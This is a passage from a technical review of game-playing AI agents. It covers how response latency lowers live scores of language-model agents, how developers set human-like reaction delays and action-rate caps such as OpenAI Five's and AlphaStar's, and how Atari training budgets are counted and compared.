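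Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, tested the effect of latency more directly in a four-player shooter. The game and each agent run in separate threads, so the game keeps running while a model chooses an action. The model then puts its action in a buffer. At every step, the game uses the action in the buffer once and clears it. If the buffer is empty, the game uses a default action, which in these experiments was to do nothing. The effective action frequency is the share of steps on which the buffer held a new action.

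They ran Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B on their own hardware, with a game step every 250 milliseconds, and added fixed delays to its answers:

| Added delay | Median total latency | Effective action frequency | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 seconds | 74% | 0.33 |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.46 seconds | 49% | 0.29 |
| 1 second | 1.21 seconds | 20% | 0.18 |
| 3 seconds | 3.21 seconds | 8% | 0.12 |

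Since only the delay changed, the lower scores in these results are due to latency. When latency is well above the step length, the effective action frequency is roughly the step length divided by the latency. For example, a step length of 0.25 and a latency of 1.21 give a frequency of about 0.21.

ROAR is particularly hard on slow models because its default action is to stand still. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 3.2 seconds per answer. With a step every 40 milliseconds, it acted on roughly one step in 80 and stood still on the rest. On the cooperative level, where four agents collect coins together, it scored 0.78 when the game waited for its answers and 0.04 when the game didn't wait. Under RealtimeBench's rule, it would have kept walking between answers, which would have raised or lowered its score.

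Wang and colleagues also wrote a simple scripted bot, which scored 0.33 or 0.34 on the cooperative level whether or not the game waited. Gemini scored more than twice as much as the bot when the game waited, but no model scored above 0.19 with a live clock.

When models play against each other, one model's latency also changes its opponents' scores. In ROAR's competitive level, Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, scored 0.09 at the slower clock setting and 0.12 at the faster one. A random agent's score rose by the same amount in a separate tournament, so the small model probably gained because its stronger opponents played worse, not because it played better.

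### Which delays to charge to the model

The seconds between a request and its answer include more than the model's computation. The request crosses the internet, may wait in a queue at the provider, and may have to be sent again if the service is busy or the user has reached a rate limit. The benchmarks disagree about which of these delays should count:

| Benchmark | Clock | Delay that counts against the model |
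|---|---|---|
| GameWorld | Paused, with a live variant | None when paused, the whole delay when live |
| OmniGameArena | Paused or latency injection | None when paused, otherwise the computing time the server reports |
| RealtimeBench | Paused or live | None when paused, otherwise the whole delay, including the network |
| ROAR | Paused or live | None when paused, otherwise the whole delay, including the network |
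| Gym-Anything-RT | Paused, slowed or live | None when paused, otherwise the whole delay |
| AFK-Bench | Paused or live | None when paused, otherwise the whole model call |

Lin and colleagues argue for counting only the computing time, since connection delays don't reflect the model's speed. But they could get a usable figure for only four of their twelve agents, so they left out the rest, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best paused score on MonsterShoot. The server's own figure also depends on the provider's hardware and on how many other requests that hardware is handling, so it isn't a fixed property of the model.

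The argument for counting all of the delay against an agent is that a player experiences all of it. Wang and colleagues accept that this makes scores hard to reproduce exactly. To limit the problem, they gave each agent its own account so that agents wouldn't compete for the same rate limit, and they published their connection speed. A round trip over their network took 33 milliseconds, about 2% of GPT-5.4's median response time of 1.5 seconds. Network delay is therefore a minor issue for most of these models, at least from a well-connected laboratory.

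The slowest responses are a bigger issue. In RealtimeBench's Snake tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a median response time of 3.3 seconds, but the slowest 5% of its responses took at least 37 seconds. Its reasoning mode was switched off, so long deliberation can't easily explain the gap. Queues and repeated requests are likelier causes, and Pan and colleagues' cost records for this model include retries. Its live score might have been different on a less busy day.

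The two positions are compatible if researchers record enough. They can log when the agent observed the game, when it sent the request, when the answer arrived and when the action took effect, along with the server's computing time if the provider reports it. They can then publish the live score and replay the same games counting only the computing time. A large gap between the two results would show that the service, not the model, determined the outcome. For the same reason, comparisons between models that run locally need a common graphics card. Pan and colleagues ran all their local models on one type of card, and Wang and colleagues used a different type.

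### Software that acts while the model thinks

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It controls what the model sees and how its answers become actions, and it can change a live score as much as switching models can. Even AtariBench's rule allowing up to ten actions per query lets a slow model do more between answers.

Zhao and colleagues went further with their harness, AutoPILOT, which gives the model three ways to act in each call. The model can send a single action, as in VISTA, or a macro, which is a list of actions that the harness carries out without looking at the screen. It can also write a controller, a short Python program that reads the screen and plays for up to two minutes without calling the model again. The model takes over again when the program finishes or signals that it needs help, or when the harness detects an event such as a scene change.

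In the spaceship shooter *Praxis Fighter X*, GPT-6.1 Sol lost three times and then wrote a controller that won. The controller finds the ship by its blue pixels and the bullets by their red and magenta pixels. It fires while moving the ship away from nearby bullets. Each step takes about 0.4 seconds, compared with a median of 6.1 seconds for a model call at low reasoning effort.

| GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate | VISTA | AutoPILOT |
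|---|---|---|
| AFK-Bench, paused | 56.1% | 73.1% |
| AFK-Bench, live | 38.3% | 68.6% |
| GameWorld, paused | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| GameWorld, live | 42.9% | 80.0% |

On GameWorld, the two harnesses were about equally successful when the clock was paused, but AutoPILOT was almost twice as successful when the clock ran live. Both used the same model, so a live score measures the model and its harness together.

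The comparison on AFK-Bench is uneven because, although both harnesses could make 100 model calls, VISTA could send at most 100 actions and AutoPILOT could send up to 2,000. The higher limit probably explains much of AutoPILOT's lead with a paused clock, where speed doesn't matter. Ouyang and colleagues' own protocol for GameWorld forbids macros and allows 100 actions, so none of these figures can be compared with the 21% on their leaderboard.

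Whether writing a program counts as playing the game depends on the benchmark's purpose. A program bypasses a test of perception and reaction, but banning programs hides a real ability if the benchmark is meant to show what a system can achieve. Aggarwal and Welleck report both figures, 9% without code and 31% with it, so readers can choose between them.

More elaborate software around a model can also make it play worse. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a memory and several rounds of reasoning per action, which raised its median latency from 3.2 to 5.9 seconds. Compared with the plain model, it played better when the game waited, only slightly better with 250-millisecond steps, and worse with 40-millisecond steps. Qwen 3.5 9B, which ran locally and still answered in under 0.2 seconds, kept some of the benefit at 250 milliseconds.

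Pan and colleagues move the slow thinking out of the game. Between games, GPT-6.1 Sol studies Jev's failures, tests alternatives in paused copies of the games and writes short instructions, such as to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev then plays alone. Pan and colleagues kept new instructions only if they raised the score on a separate set of tasks. After two rounds, Jev's live average on the test tasks rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six games, at a total cost of about $24.

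The same instructions raised the average score of another decision model, StartLux 4B, from 12.2 to 25.1. But about four fifths of that gain came from one game, the obstacle course Temple, where its score rose from 2 to 65. With only ten test tasks per game, a jump in one game can account for most of the change in a six-game average.

### Training a model for live play

Instructions leave the model itself unchanged. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model that answers in about 65 milliseconds. It practised ROAR's single-player level for 30,000 steps, and the game waited for it throughout. They then tested it with and without a live clock:

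| Game step | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 250 milliseconds | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 40 milliseconds | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The model's response time hardly changed, so the gains came from better decisions. Skills learned while the game paused for the model therefore carried over to live play, although the score with 40-millisecond steps was still less than half the score when the game paused.

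A model can't learn to cope with its own delay if the clock is paused while it practices. Before training, Gemma had a new action ready on only about half of the 40-millisecond steps, but during practice it had one on every step. Training with the clock running would include steps without a new action, and the model could learn, for example, to aim ahead of a moving target. But the experience it collected would depend on the speed of the training computer, so another team with a faster graphics card might end up with a different model from the same code.

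## Limiting reaction time and action rate for play against humans

Language models lose live games because they answer too slowly, but agents with small networks can respond within a frame or two and never miss a click, so they may beat people on speed alone. Developers therefore often delay an agent's reactions or cap the number of actions it can take before it plays against people. They have chosen different limits, and a limit that looks human on average can still leave the agent much faster than people in the moments that decide a game.

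### What a fair match could mean

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, reviewed famous matches between people and programs, from backgammon to Dota 2. They list seven ways in which the two sides can be unequal:

- Input: one player sees a screen, while the other receives a list of exact positions.
- Output: the players differ in speed, precision or available actions.
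- Experience: one has played far more games.
- Knowledge: one has an opening book or a table of solved endgames.
- Compute: one can calculate more.
- Psychology: one gets tired or nervous.
- Common sense: one knows, without having played, that coins are good and dragons are dangerous.

A developer can try to match a program to human players in perception (input), motor limits (output) or resources (experience, knowledge and compute). Fatigue and common sense are harder to equalise. Canaan and colleagues point out that imitating nerves by adding noise to a program's play in tense positions would defeat the purpose of building a strong player.

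Perception and motor limits hardly matter in board games. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and using a robot arm instead would not have made its matches against Go professionals fairer. In video games, these limits are the main subject of dispute. Sports make a similar distinction between physical advantages and skill. Organisers create weight classes and ban some drugs, but they count knowledge and calm nerves as part of a player's skill.

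Canaan and colleagues conclude that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could compete on completely fair terms. They take a more modest aim from robot soccer, which is to preserve the essence of the game. A robot could win by running much faster than any person, without being better at soccer. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's researchers similarly explain that they limited their agent because the game's designers had human limits in mind, so removing those limits changes the game.

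Whether to limit an agent's speed depends on the purpose of the match. Speed is an advantage in many real tasks, and Canaan and colleagues note that an ability that seems unfair in a game could be very useful elsewhere. Limits matter when a developer wants to show that an agent makes better decisions than people do.

### How a reaction delay adds up

OpenAI Five is an agent that plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain its reaction delay frame by frame. The game runs at 30 frames a second and the agent has a frame skip of 4, so it receives a new observation every 133 milliseconds. To use their hardware efficiently, the developers let the game play on for the next four frames while the network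 chooses an action. They call this lag the action offset. If the agent receives frames 1 to 4 together, then

- during frames 5 to 8, the network computes and the game carries out the previous action
- on frame 9, the new action takes effect

OpenAI Five responds 5 frames (167 milliseconds) after an event on frame 4 of its four-frame cycle and 8 frames (267 milliseconds) after an event on frame 1. The average is 6.5 frames (217 milliseconds). Berner and colleagues compare this with a human reaction time of 250 milliseconds in controlled experiments, and think humans probably react more slowly in a real Dota game.

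The delay does not depend on the computer's speed, because in the training set-up the game pauses if the next action isn't ready. The agent could also choose the exact frame within each skip on which to act, for more precise timing. It never learned to use this option, and acting on the first frame worked better.

However, a matching delay doesn't make perception equal. At every decision, OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 values that describe everything its team can see, while a person has to move the view around the map and click on units to get the same information. Berner and colleagues don't believe that this introduces a significant bias. Others disagreed, and Canaan and colleagues cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who thought that the agents interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people, even with a nominal reaction time of 200 milliseconds. In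 a laboratory reaction test, a person waits for one expected signal and presses one button, but in a fight between ten heroes they first have to notice which event matters.

### Different delays, all described as human

Developers have used several methods to slow their agents down. Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, trained agents for Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game that runs at 60 frames a second. They put each chosen action into a queue, so that it took effect *d* decisions later. With a frame skip of *f*, they give

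average reaction delay = d × f + (f − 1) ÷ 2 frames

With a queue of six decisions and a frame skip of 2, the delay is 12 frames in the queue plus an average wait of half a frame for the next decision. The total is 12.5 frames, or 208 milliseconds at 60 frames per second.

For OpenAI Five, with an offset of one decision and a frame skip of 4, the formula gives 5.5 frames instead of OpenAI's 6.5. The extra frame seems to come from OpenAI counting the frame on which the event appears. The difference is only 33 milliseconds in Dota 2, but two published delays are comparable only if they are measured from the same point.

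Tencent's researchers chose a fixed delay for their agent in Honor of Kings, a game similar to Dota 2. *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020) reports that the agent saw the game two frames late, a delay of 133 milliseconds at 66.7 milliseconds per frame. Processing and transmission added about 55 milliseconds, for a total of 188. The researchers could set the delay only in whole frames, and a third frame would have brought the total to about 255 milliseconds. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later agent with the same imposed delay and about 60 milliseconds of other delays.

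| Agent | Imposed delay | Other delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smash Bros., 2017 | None | Frame skip of 2 | 33 ms |
| Smash Bros., 2018 | 12 or 14 frames | Frame skip of 2 | 208 or 242 ms |
| OpenAI Five | 4 frames | Frame skip of 4 | 167 to 267 ms |
| Blade & Soul | 230 ms on average | Not stated | 230 ms on average |
| Honor of Kings, imitation learning | 133 ms | About 55 ms | 188 ms |
| Honor of Kings, reinforcement learning | 133 ms | About 60 ms | 193 ms |

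These totals do not all measure the same thing. OpenAI's range includes the wait for the next decision, but the Honor of Kings sums do not list one. Part of the Honor of Kings delay depends on the hardware and the network connection, so it could change on another computer.

The developers also disagreed about how fast people react. Firoiu and colleagues put the average person's reaction time to something they see at about 250 milliseconds and considered 200 the lowest plausible figure. The developers of the Blade & Soul agent used 230 milliseconds as the average for professionals at that game. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent for a one-on-one version of Honor of Kings that chooses an action every 133 milliseconds, which the paper says is about the response time of top amateurs. But 133 milliseconds is the interval between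 the agent's actions, and with no other delay, an agent that acts that often would react after about 67 milliseconds on average.

### What a human delay costs the agent

An early Smash Bros. agent shows how much fast reactions can help. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained it by self-play for two weeks and took it to two tournaments. Its reaction time was 2 frames, or 33 milliseconds. It faced ten players ranked between 16th and 70th and scored more knockouts than it suffered against each of them, 65 to 36 in total.

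Firoiu and colleagues chose the character Captain Falcon, whose attacks take around 15 frames to become active. They thought he was perhaps the popular character who benefits least from fast reactions. When they added a delay, the agents remained fairly strong at 2 or 4 frames, but their performance dropped sharply at around 6 to 10. If these are game frames, a delay of 6 to 10 frames is 100 to 167 milliseconds, which is still faster than a person's reaction time.

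In the 2018 study, Firoiu and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games for 200 million frames each, with a frame skip of 4 and delays of zero to five decisions, or up to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays significantly lowered scores in every game except Ms. Pac-Man, where the results were mixed. Delay also hurt agents that learned to beat the built-in opponent in Smash Bros.

As in Ramstedt and Pal's real-time games, a delayed agent has to account for actions it has chosen that haven't yet taken effect, but here there can be several of them. With the 54 actions of the 2017 agent and a queue of six, there are about 25 billion possible queues (54⁶). A Smash Bros. character can also be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping or being stunned, and the best action depends on the state.

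Firoiu and colleagues therefore gave the agent a second network that starts from the latest observation, applies the queued actions one by one and predicts the situation in which the new action will take effect. The agent chooses its action for that predicted situation. The researchers compare this to human vision, which seems to show moving objects slightly ahead of where the eye last registered them.

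Three agents played against Professor Pro, then the top player in the UK and 41st in the world. The first player to score four knockouts won each game.

| Average delay | Prediction | Training | Agent's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 ms | No | 7 days | 0–6 |
| 208 ms | Yes | 3 days | 3–5 |
| 242 ms | Yes | 10 days | 2–5 |

With so few games, the difference between no wins in six and three in eight could easily be chance. Better evidence for the prediction network comes from training matches between agents with the same delay. The agent that predicted the full length of its delay won clearly, but the predicting agents did slightly worse against the game's built-in opponent. That opponent is mostly predictable and easy to exploit, and the extra network slowed down both play and training. Testing only against the built-in opponent would have favoured the wrong design for playing people.

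The prediction network also limits how long an agent's reaction time can be. With a queue of nine decisions, about 308 milliseconds, the agent had to predict so many steps that it couldn't keep up with the live game, so the researchers could not test it against people.

### Equal reactions and unequal stamina

The Blade & Soul matches show how an agent can still have an advantage with a realistic delay. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained three agents for one-on-one fights in this commercial game, using different rewards to give each its own style. The aggressive agent, for example, was penalized more for each moment the fight lasted and for keeping its distance. All three had an average delay of 230 milliseconds. The agents and the professionals played the same type of character with the same skills.

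| Opponents | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1, before the event | 5–1 | 2–1 | 1–2 |
| Professional 2, before the event | 4–0 | 2–4 | 4–1 |
| Three professionals at the 2018 World Championship | 2–0 | 1–2 | 0–2 |
| Total | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The agents won 62% of their games overall, but the aggressive agent won 92% of its games, while the other two together won 10 of 22. If the games were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The games are not fully independent, since two players account for most of them and chose how often to play each agent.

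In an interview after the first tests, the developers learned one reason for the gap. People often need a break between exchanges, and the aggressive agent never gave them one. Reaction delay does not prevent this, because it limits how soon an agent responds, not how long it can keep up the pressure. In the terms of Canaan and colleagues, the developers had addressed one part of output fairness but not psychological fairness. The headline figure of 62% therefore combines results from agents that were about as good as professionals with results from one that may have won partly by wearing them out.

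### Which attacks a player can answer

In a fighting game, the effect of a delay depends on how long each attack takes. An attack has a startup phase before it can hit, an active phase in which it can, and a recovery phase in which the attacker is vulnerable. The defender has to respond during the startup to block on reaction, and strike during the recovery to punish a missed attack.

*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) presents a research environment that makes this easy to study. It uses Footsies, an open-source fighting game with simple rules. There is no health bar, and a player loses the round when a special attack hits. Players can block up to three attacks, and the next one breaks their guard. The game leaves out long chains of attacks, so play centers on spacing, timing and guessing the opponent's next move. Each agent receives an exact description of both players, except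 for the opponent's progress in charging a special attack, which a human opponent couldn't see either.

The game runs at 60 frames a second, and the default settings are a frame skip of 4 and an action delay of 8 frames. The delay must be a multiple of the frame skip. An attack can begin just before the agent's next decision or just after one, so the total response time ranges from the delay to the delay plus 4 frames.

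The special attack N_SPECIAL has a startup of 11 frames. If the agent makes a decision on the frame where the attack begins, its block takes effect 8 frames later, which is soon enough. If it has to wait the full 4 frames for its next decision, the block takes effect after 12 frames, one frame too late. At the default delay, an agent can block this attack on reaction only some of the time. The table applies the same calculation to all four attacks.

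| Attack | Startup | Recovery | Block at delay 0 | Block at delay 8 | Block at delay 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N_ATTACK | 4 frames | 16 frames | Always | Never | Never |
| B_ATTACK | 3 frames | 15 frames | Sometimes | Never | Never |
| N_SPECIAL | 11 frames | 29 frames | Always | Sometimes | Never |
| B_SPECIAL | 2 frames | 47 frames | Sometimes | Never | Never |

Firoiu and colleagues considered 200 milliseconds, or 12 frames, the fastest plausible human reaction. With that delay, a defender cannot block any of these attacks on reaction and has to predict them, while an agent with no delay can wait for the opponent to move and then respond. Even with a 12-frame delay, a defender can still punish a missed special attack, which leaves the attacker open for 29 or 47 frames. A counterattack also takes a few frames to start, so the defender has less time to spare after ordinary attacks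 than the recovery figures suggest.

McDonald and colleagues trained agents through self-play with reaction delays of 0 and 12 frames, using five seeds for each delay and keeping everything else the same. The agents without a delay won more often against an opponent that pressed random buttons. But they did very badly against an opponent that never did anything, while the agents with the 12-frame delay beat it nearly every time. An agent that has learned only to react has nothing to react to when the opponent stands still, so the match runs out of time and ends in a draw.

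The experiment shows that the delay changes what an agent learns, but not which agent would do better against people. Agents with faster reactions did better against the random opponent, but both test opponents are very weak. McDonald and colleagues also report that very high delays produce nearly random play, so a stricter limit does not necessarily make the game a better test of strategy.

### Why average action rates mislead

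Reaction delay limits when an agent can first respond, and a cap on actions per minute (APM) limits how much it can do after that. A Smash Bros. agent with a frame skip of 2 makes 30 decisions a second, or 1,800 a minute. Firoiu and colleagues estimate that even top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400 APM.

Researchers usually check whether an agent's action rate is fair by comparing its average with that of human players. In Honor of Kings, Tencent's later agent averaged 80.5 actions per minute (APM) and top players averaged 80.3. The agent played at 300 APM or more for 5% of the time, and the players did so for 4%. With its action rate limited to this level, the agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams. The averages do not show whether the agent's actions in its fastest moments were more valuable than the players'.

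That question was central to a dispute over AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II. In this game, players build bases and armies while fighting in several places at once, and quick, precise control of individual soldiers can defeat a larger army. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, five games to none each, and DeepMind announced the results in January 2019.

DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's actions over four overlapping periods, using figures from human play. The game ignored anything above the caps.

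| Period | Cap in APM | Actions allowed in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

An agent can stay within all these caps and still act extremely quickly in battle. Suppose it uses 50 actions in a 5-second fight and another 130 over the remaining 55 seconds of the minute. Its average is then 180 APM, well below a professional's. Because no cap applied to periods shorter than 5 seconds, it could even issue all 50 actions within one second.

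Human players also reach 600 APM over 5 seconds, but their 50 commands are not all precise. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the replays, which record every command. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270. Their 5-second peaks were 495 and 615, so AlphaStar looks slower on both measures.

However, MaNa reached his peak action rates early in the game by switching rapidly back and forth between his workers and his main building, without giving either a new command. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where it moved units out of danger, concentrated its fire and used special abilities. Korzekwa also describes a 10-second stretch in which Serral, a top player, reached 600 actions per minute (APM). Many of those actions repeated a single order to produce new units, which a player can do by holding down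 a key.

Korzekwa tested the value of such extra actions by playing one match normally, at an average of 50 APM, and another in which he added as many pointless commands as he could, at 130 APM. He thought he played about equally well in both.

He then compared fighting speeds in 15 replays of professional matches. The players' 5-second peaks often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but mostly lay between 200 and 350 in combat. A few combat peaks were higher, but he could not confirm that anyone exceeded 400 to 450 once he excluded repeated clicks and orders to the base. AlphaStar needed a combat peak of nearly 500 in every game it won against MaNa. It averaged more than 500 for longer than 5 seconds on six occasions.

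Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the matches. MaNa also thought the agent had beaten him through its control of units, not its decisions. But the measurements are rough. Korzekwa judged by eye whether a player was fighting, and said he was not an expert at the game. His software could misplace events by a few seconds, which matters because the periods last only five seconds. He also chose the players from suggestions on Reddit. Some error would not eliminate the gap between 500 and 350, but the exact human limit remains uncertain.

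DeepMind put AlphaStar's average reaction time at 350 milliseconds, longer than most figures developers use for people. About 250 milliseconds of this was the time between its looks at the game. The network chose when to look again, so it could wait longer in quiet periods and less in a fight. The average can therefore hide faster reactions, just as average APM can hide bursts of actions.

### The camera and the stricter cap

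In its ten wins, AlphaStar could see every part of the map that its units revealed, all at once. A human player sees one screenful and has to move the game's camera to look elsewhere, which takes actions and attention. According to DeepMind, games took two to three times as many moves when the agent had to control a camera. A cap on actions is therefore less strict for a player that doesn't have to move a camera.

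DeepMind trained another version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live match in January 2019. The result suggests that the full view had helped the earlier agents, but one game cannot show how much, because other things had changed too. Korzekwa points out that the new version had trained for only half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. During training, agents with that little practice had lost 94% of their games against the stronger ones. He also notes that MaNa had found a tactic the new version could not handle, and the earlier agents might have had the same weakness.

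The version that DeepMind entered on the public StarCraft II server later that year had to control the camera in every game. It reached the top league. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the new cap in a footnote as 22 agent actions in any 5 seconds. One agent action can include selecting units, choosing an ability and giving it a target. Moving the camera also counts as one of the 22.

| Setting | First ten matches | Public server |
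|---|---|---|
| View | All visible parts of the map | One screen, with a camera |
| Cap over 5 seconds | 50 agent actions | 22 agent actions |
| Camera moves | None needed | Count towards the cap |

The new limit allowed 264 agent actions a minute, but the game's own APM counter counts each one as up to three actions, so it could show as many as 792. The same cap can look well below or well above a professional's peak, depending on the unit. It is also unclear how repeated commands count. Packt's *DeepMind AI's AlphaStar achieves Grandmaster level in StarCraft II* describes the limit as 22 non-duplicated actions, which would leave room for extra repeats. The old and new caps may also count actions differently, so the drop from 50 to 22 only approximates how much stricter the rule became.

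Korzekwa checked action rates more directly by examining replays from players who believed they had met AlphaStar on the server. In those games, the agent's peaks never exceeded 380 APM, and the highest did not occur in combat. DeepMind's researchers also report that the agent's peak action rates were substantially lower than humans'.

TLO helped DeepMind set the new limits, and said that the agent had excellent control but didn't feel superhuman. MaNa said that the caps and the camera made the games compelling, though he could still spot weaknesses. Their opinions are useful because professionals can recognise impossible play that an APM counter misses. But TLO was judging rules he had helped to write, so asking professionals who had no part in the project would have been a stronger test.

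### Matching human limits or staying below them

Even with a record of every command, Korzekwa found it surprisingly hard to separate necessary actions from useful but easy ones and from pointless clicks. He thought months of work might bring him closer to an answer but would still leave some uncertainty about human performance. Human limits also vary between players and situations, so any single number for human speed ignores some of the variation. An average professional reacts more slowly than the fastest one, and a player who expects an attack responds sooner than one who is looking elsewhere.

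A developer can avoid the problem by choosing limits clearly stricter than those of strong players. Among the winning professionals in Korzekwa's replays, the lowest combat peak was 215 APM over 5 seconds, or about 18 actions. He suggests this would be a reasonable limit, because a person can win at the highest level without exceeding it. Some StarCraft players went further and said they would only be impressed by an agent that won with a lower action rate than a human's.

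A win under such limits is much easier to interpret, since speed is an unlikely explanation, but a loss is less informative because the limits themselves may have caused it. Low caps also don't remove advantages such as accuracy. An agent limited to 18 actions in 5 seconds can still place each one exactly, while a hurried person misclicks. To equalize motor limits, a developer would also have to make the agent's fast clicks less accurate, which none of these projects reports doing.

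Action-rate caps should count every action in the same unit for both sides and apply over short periods as well as long ones. The reaction delay should include the wait for the next decision and the computing time, and it should suit the game. In Footsies, an agent with a delay of 8 frames can sometimes block one special attack, while a delay of 12 frames prevents this. Both delays might seem human in a game where timing matters less.

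Developers would learn more from testing several limits than from choosing one. If an agent's win rate stays the same as its delay rises from 200 to 350 milliseconds, disagreement about the exact human figure matters little, but if the win rate falls steeply, the result depends largely on the delay chosen. Matches against professionals are too scarce for all of these tests. Tencent needed ten weeks to play 42 such matches. Developers could instead run the full range against strong programs, training a separate agent for each limit, and keep the human matches for the strictest limit at which the agent still plays well.

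## Setting and reporting the training budget

Training a separate agent for each reaction limit takes a lot of compute, and how well each agent plays depends on how much training it gets. Researchers can set the training budget in game frames, decisions, gradient updates, wall-clock hours or hardware-hours, and the choice of unit can change which of two agents ranks higher.

### What each unit holds equal

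| Unit | What it holds equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Game frames | Amount of play | Computation per frame |
| Decisions | Number of choices | Amount of play, if the frame skips differ |
| Gradient updates | Number of adjustments to the network | Size of each update, amount of play |
| Hours | Time until the result | Amount of hardware |
| Hardware-hours | Time multiplied by the number of devices | Type of device, supporting processors |

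Budgets counted in frames or decisions don't depend on the computer, so they are the easiest to match. But they don't limit computation, so an agent can stay within 400,000 frames and still train on them for days.

The number of gradient updates is an unreliable measure of computation because one update can require much more computation than another. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) compares its method with R2D2, an older agent with a memory of earlier screens. With the published settings, one R2D2 update needs 15,360 passes through the image-processing part of the network, compared with 512 for the newer method.

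Hardware-hours are similarly hard to compare. An hour on a data-centre graphics card does not equal an hour on a gaming card, and a card may sit idle while slow processors run the game.

### The same runs on two axes

Large training systems split the work between actors, which play the game to collect experience, and a learner, which uses that experience to adjust the network. Hoffman, Shahriari and colleagues (2020) describe Acme, a DeepMind library that can run the same agent as a single process or with many actors in parallel. They found that the more parallel versions mostly performed equally well, just faster. The learning curves of such versions nearly coincide when plotted against actor decisions but separate when plotted against hours.

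Measuring the training budget in time instead of decisions can also reverse a ranking. Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Cleanba*, trained agents on Breakout for 100 million decisions with 16, 32, 64 and 128 graphics cards, doubling the number of games and the batch size each time. The smaller batches learned more per decision, especially in the first 40 million, but the larger batches reached given scores in less time. With 128 cards, the system took about 403,000 decisions a second, fast enough to complete 77 days of play in about four minutes. Huang and colleagues ran each size only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

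The ranking of different algorithms can also depend on whether a paper plots performance against frames or against training time. Clark and colleagues compared their agent with EfficientZero V2 and BBF, two agents designed to learn from very little play. Those two need far fewer frames, but the agent by Clark and colleagues gains more performance per hour of training.

### Atari budgets from two hours to 40 years

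DQN's 200 million frames per game became the usual Atari budget, but over the next few years parallel systems made much larger ones possible:

| Setting | Frames per game | Equivalent playing time |
|---|---|---|
| Atari 100k | 400,000 | 1.85 hours |
| Short training run | 10 million | 46 hours |
| DQN and most later agents | 200 million | 38.6 days |
| SEED RL (2019) | 40 billion | 21 years |
| Agent57 (2020) | Nearly 80 billion | About 40 years |

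Huang and colleagues report that SEED RL, a Google system, trained on 40 billion frames in 40 hours per game. DeepMind's Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human reference score on all 57 games of the usual benchmark. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes its success to a meta-controller, which adjusts how the agent learns in each game. Agent57 needed roughly 400 times DQN's training budget. In 2023, Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind cut that requirement about 200-fold with a successor, MEME, which beat the human reference score on every game within 390 million frames.

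Scores from different training budgets are hard to compare. Published scores exist at three of these budgets for DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and trains inside it. The scores in the table come from the comparisons in *NASDAQ*, in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) and in the paper by Clark and colleagues.

| Game | 400,000 frames | 10 million | 200 million | Human reference |
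|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 1,062 | 7,319 | 441,763 | 8,503 |
| Battle Zone | 20,300 | 22,599 | 419,653 | 37,188 |
| Boxing | 82 | 97 | 100 | 12 |
| Breakout | 10 | 137 | 384 | 30 |
| Chopper Command | 2,222 | 15,172 | 802,698 | 7,388 |

On Battle Zone, 25 times as much play raised the score by about a tenth, and the next 20-fold increase multiplied it by almost 19. On Boxing, the agent's score was already near the maximum at the smallest budget. Other settings also differ between the benchmarks and may explain part of each change, but no simple formula could convert the scores in one column into those in the next.

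### 200 million frames on a desktop computer

Clark and colleagues started from BTR ("Beyond the Rainbow"), a faster and stronger successor to Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. They added a memory of the last 160 decisions, or nearly 11 seconds of play.

Memory normally takes a lot of computation because the learner has to process every remembered screen again at each update. RISE avoids this by passing each screen once through a fixed network and storing the result. Only the current screen goes through the part that is still being trained. On a five-game test, BTR with RISE scored 22.9% higher than BTR with an ordinary memory and took 84% less time. The ordinary memory was limited to 20 decisions because training with a memory of 160 would have taken more than 300 hours.

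The table gives final results after 200 million frames on 57 games with sticky actions. The shortfall is the average amount by which an agent falls below human level, counting games where it beats the human as zero.

| Agent | Median human-normalised score | Games above human | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 59% | 19 | 0.439 |
| Rainbow | 149% | 40 | 0.210 |
| BTR | 420% | 49 | 0.121 |
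| BTR with RISE | 613% | 50 | 0.097 |
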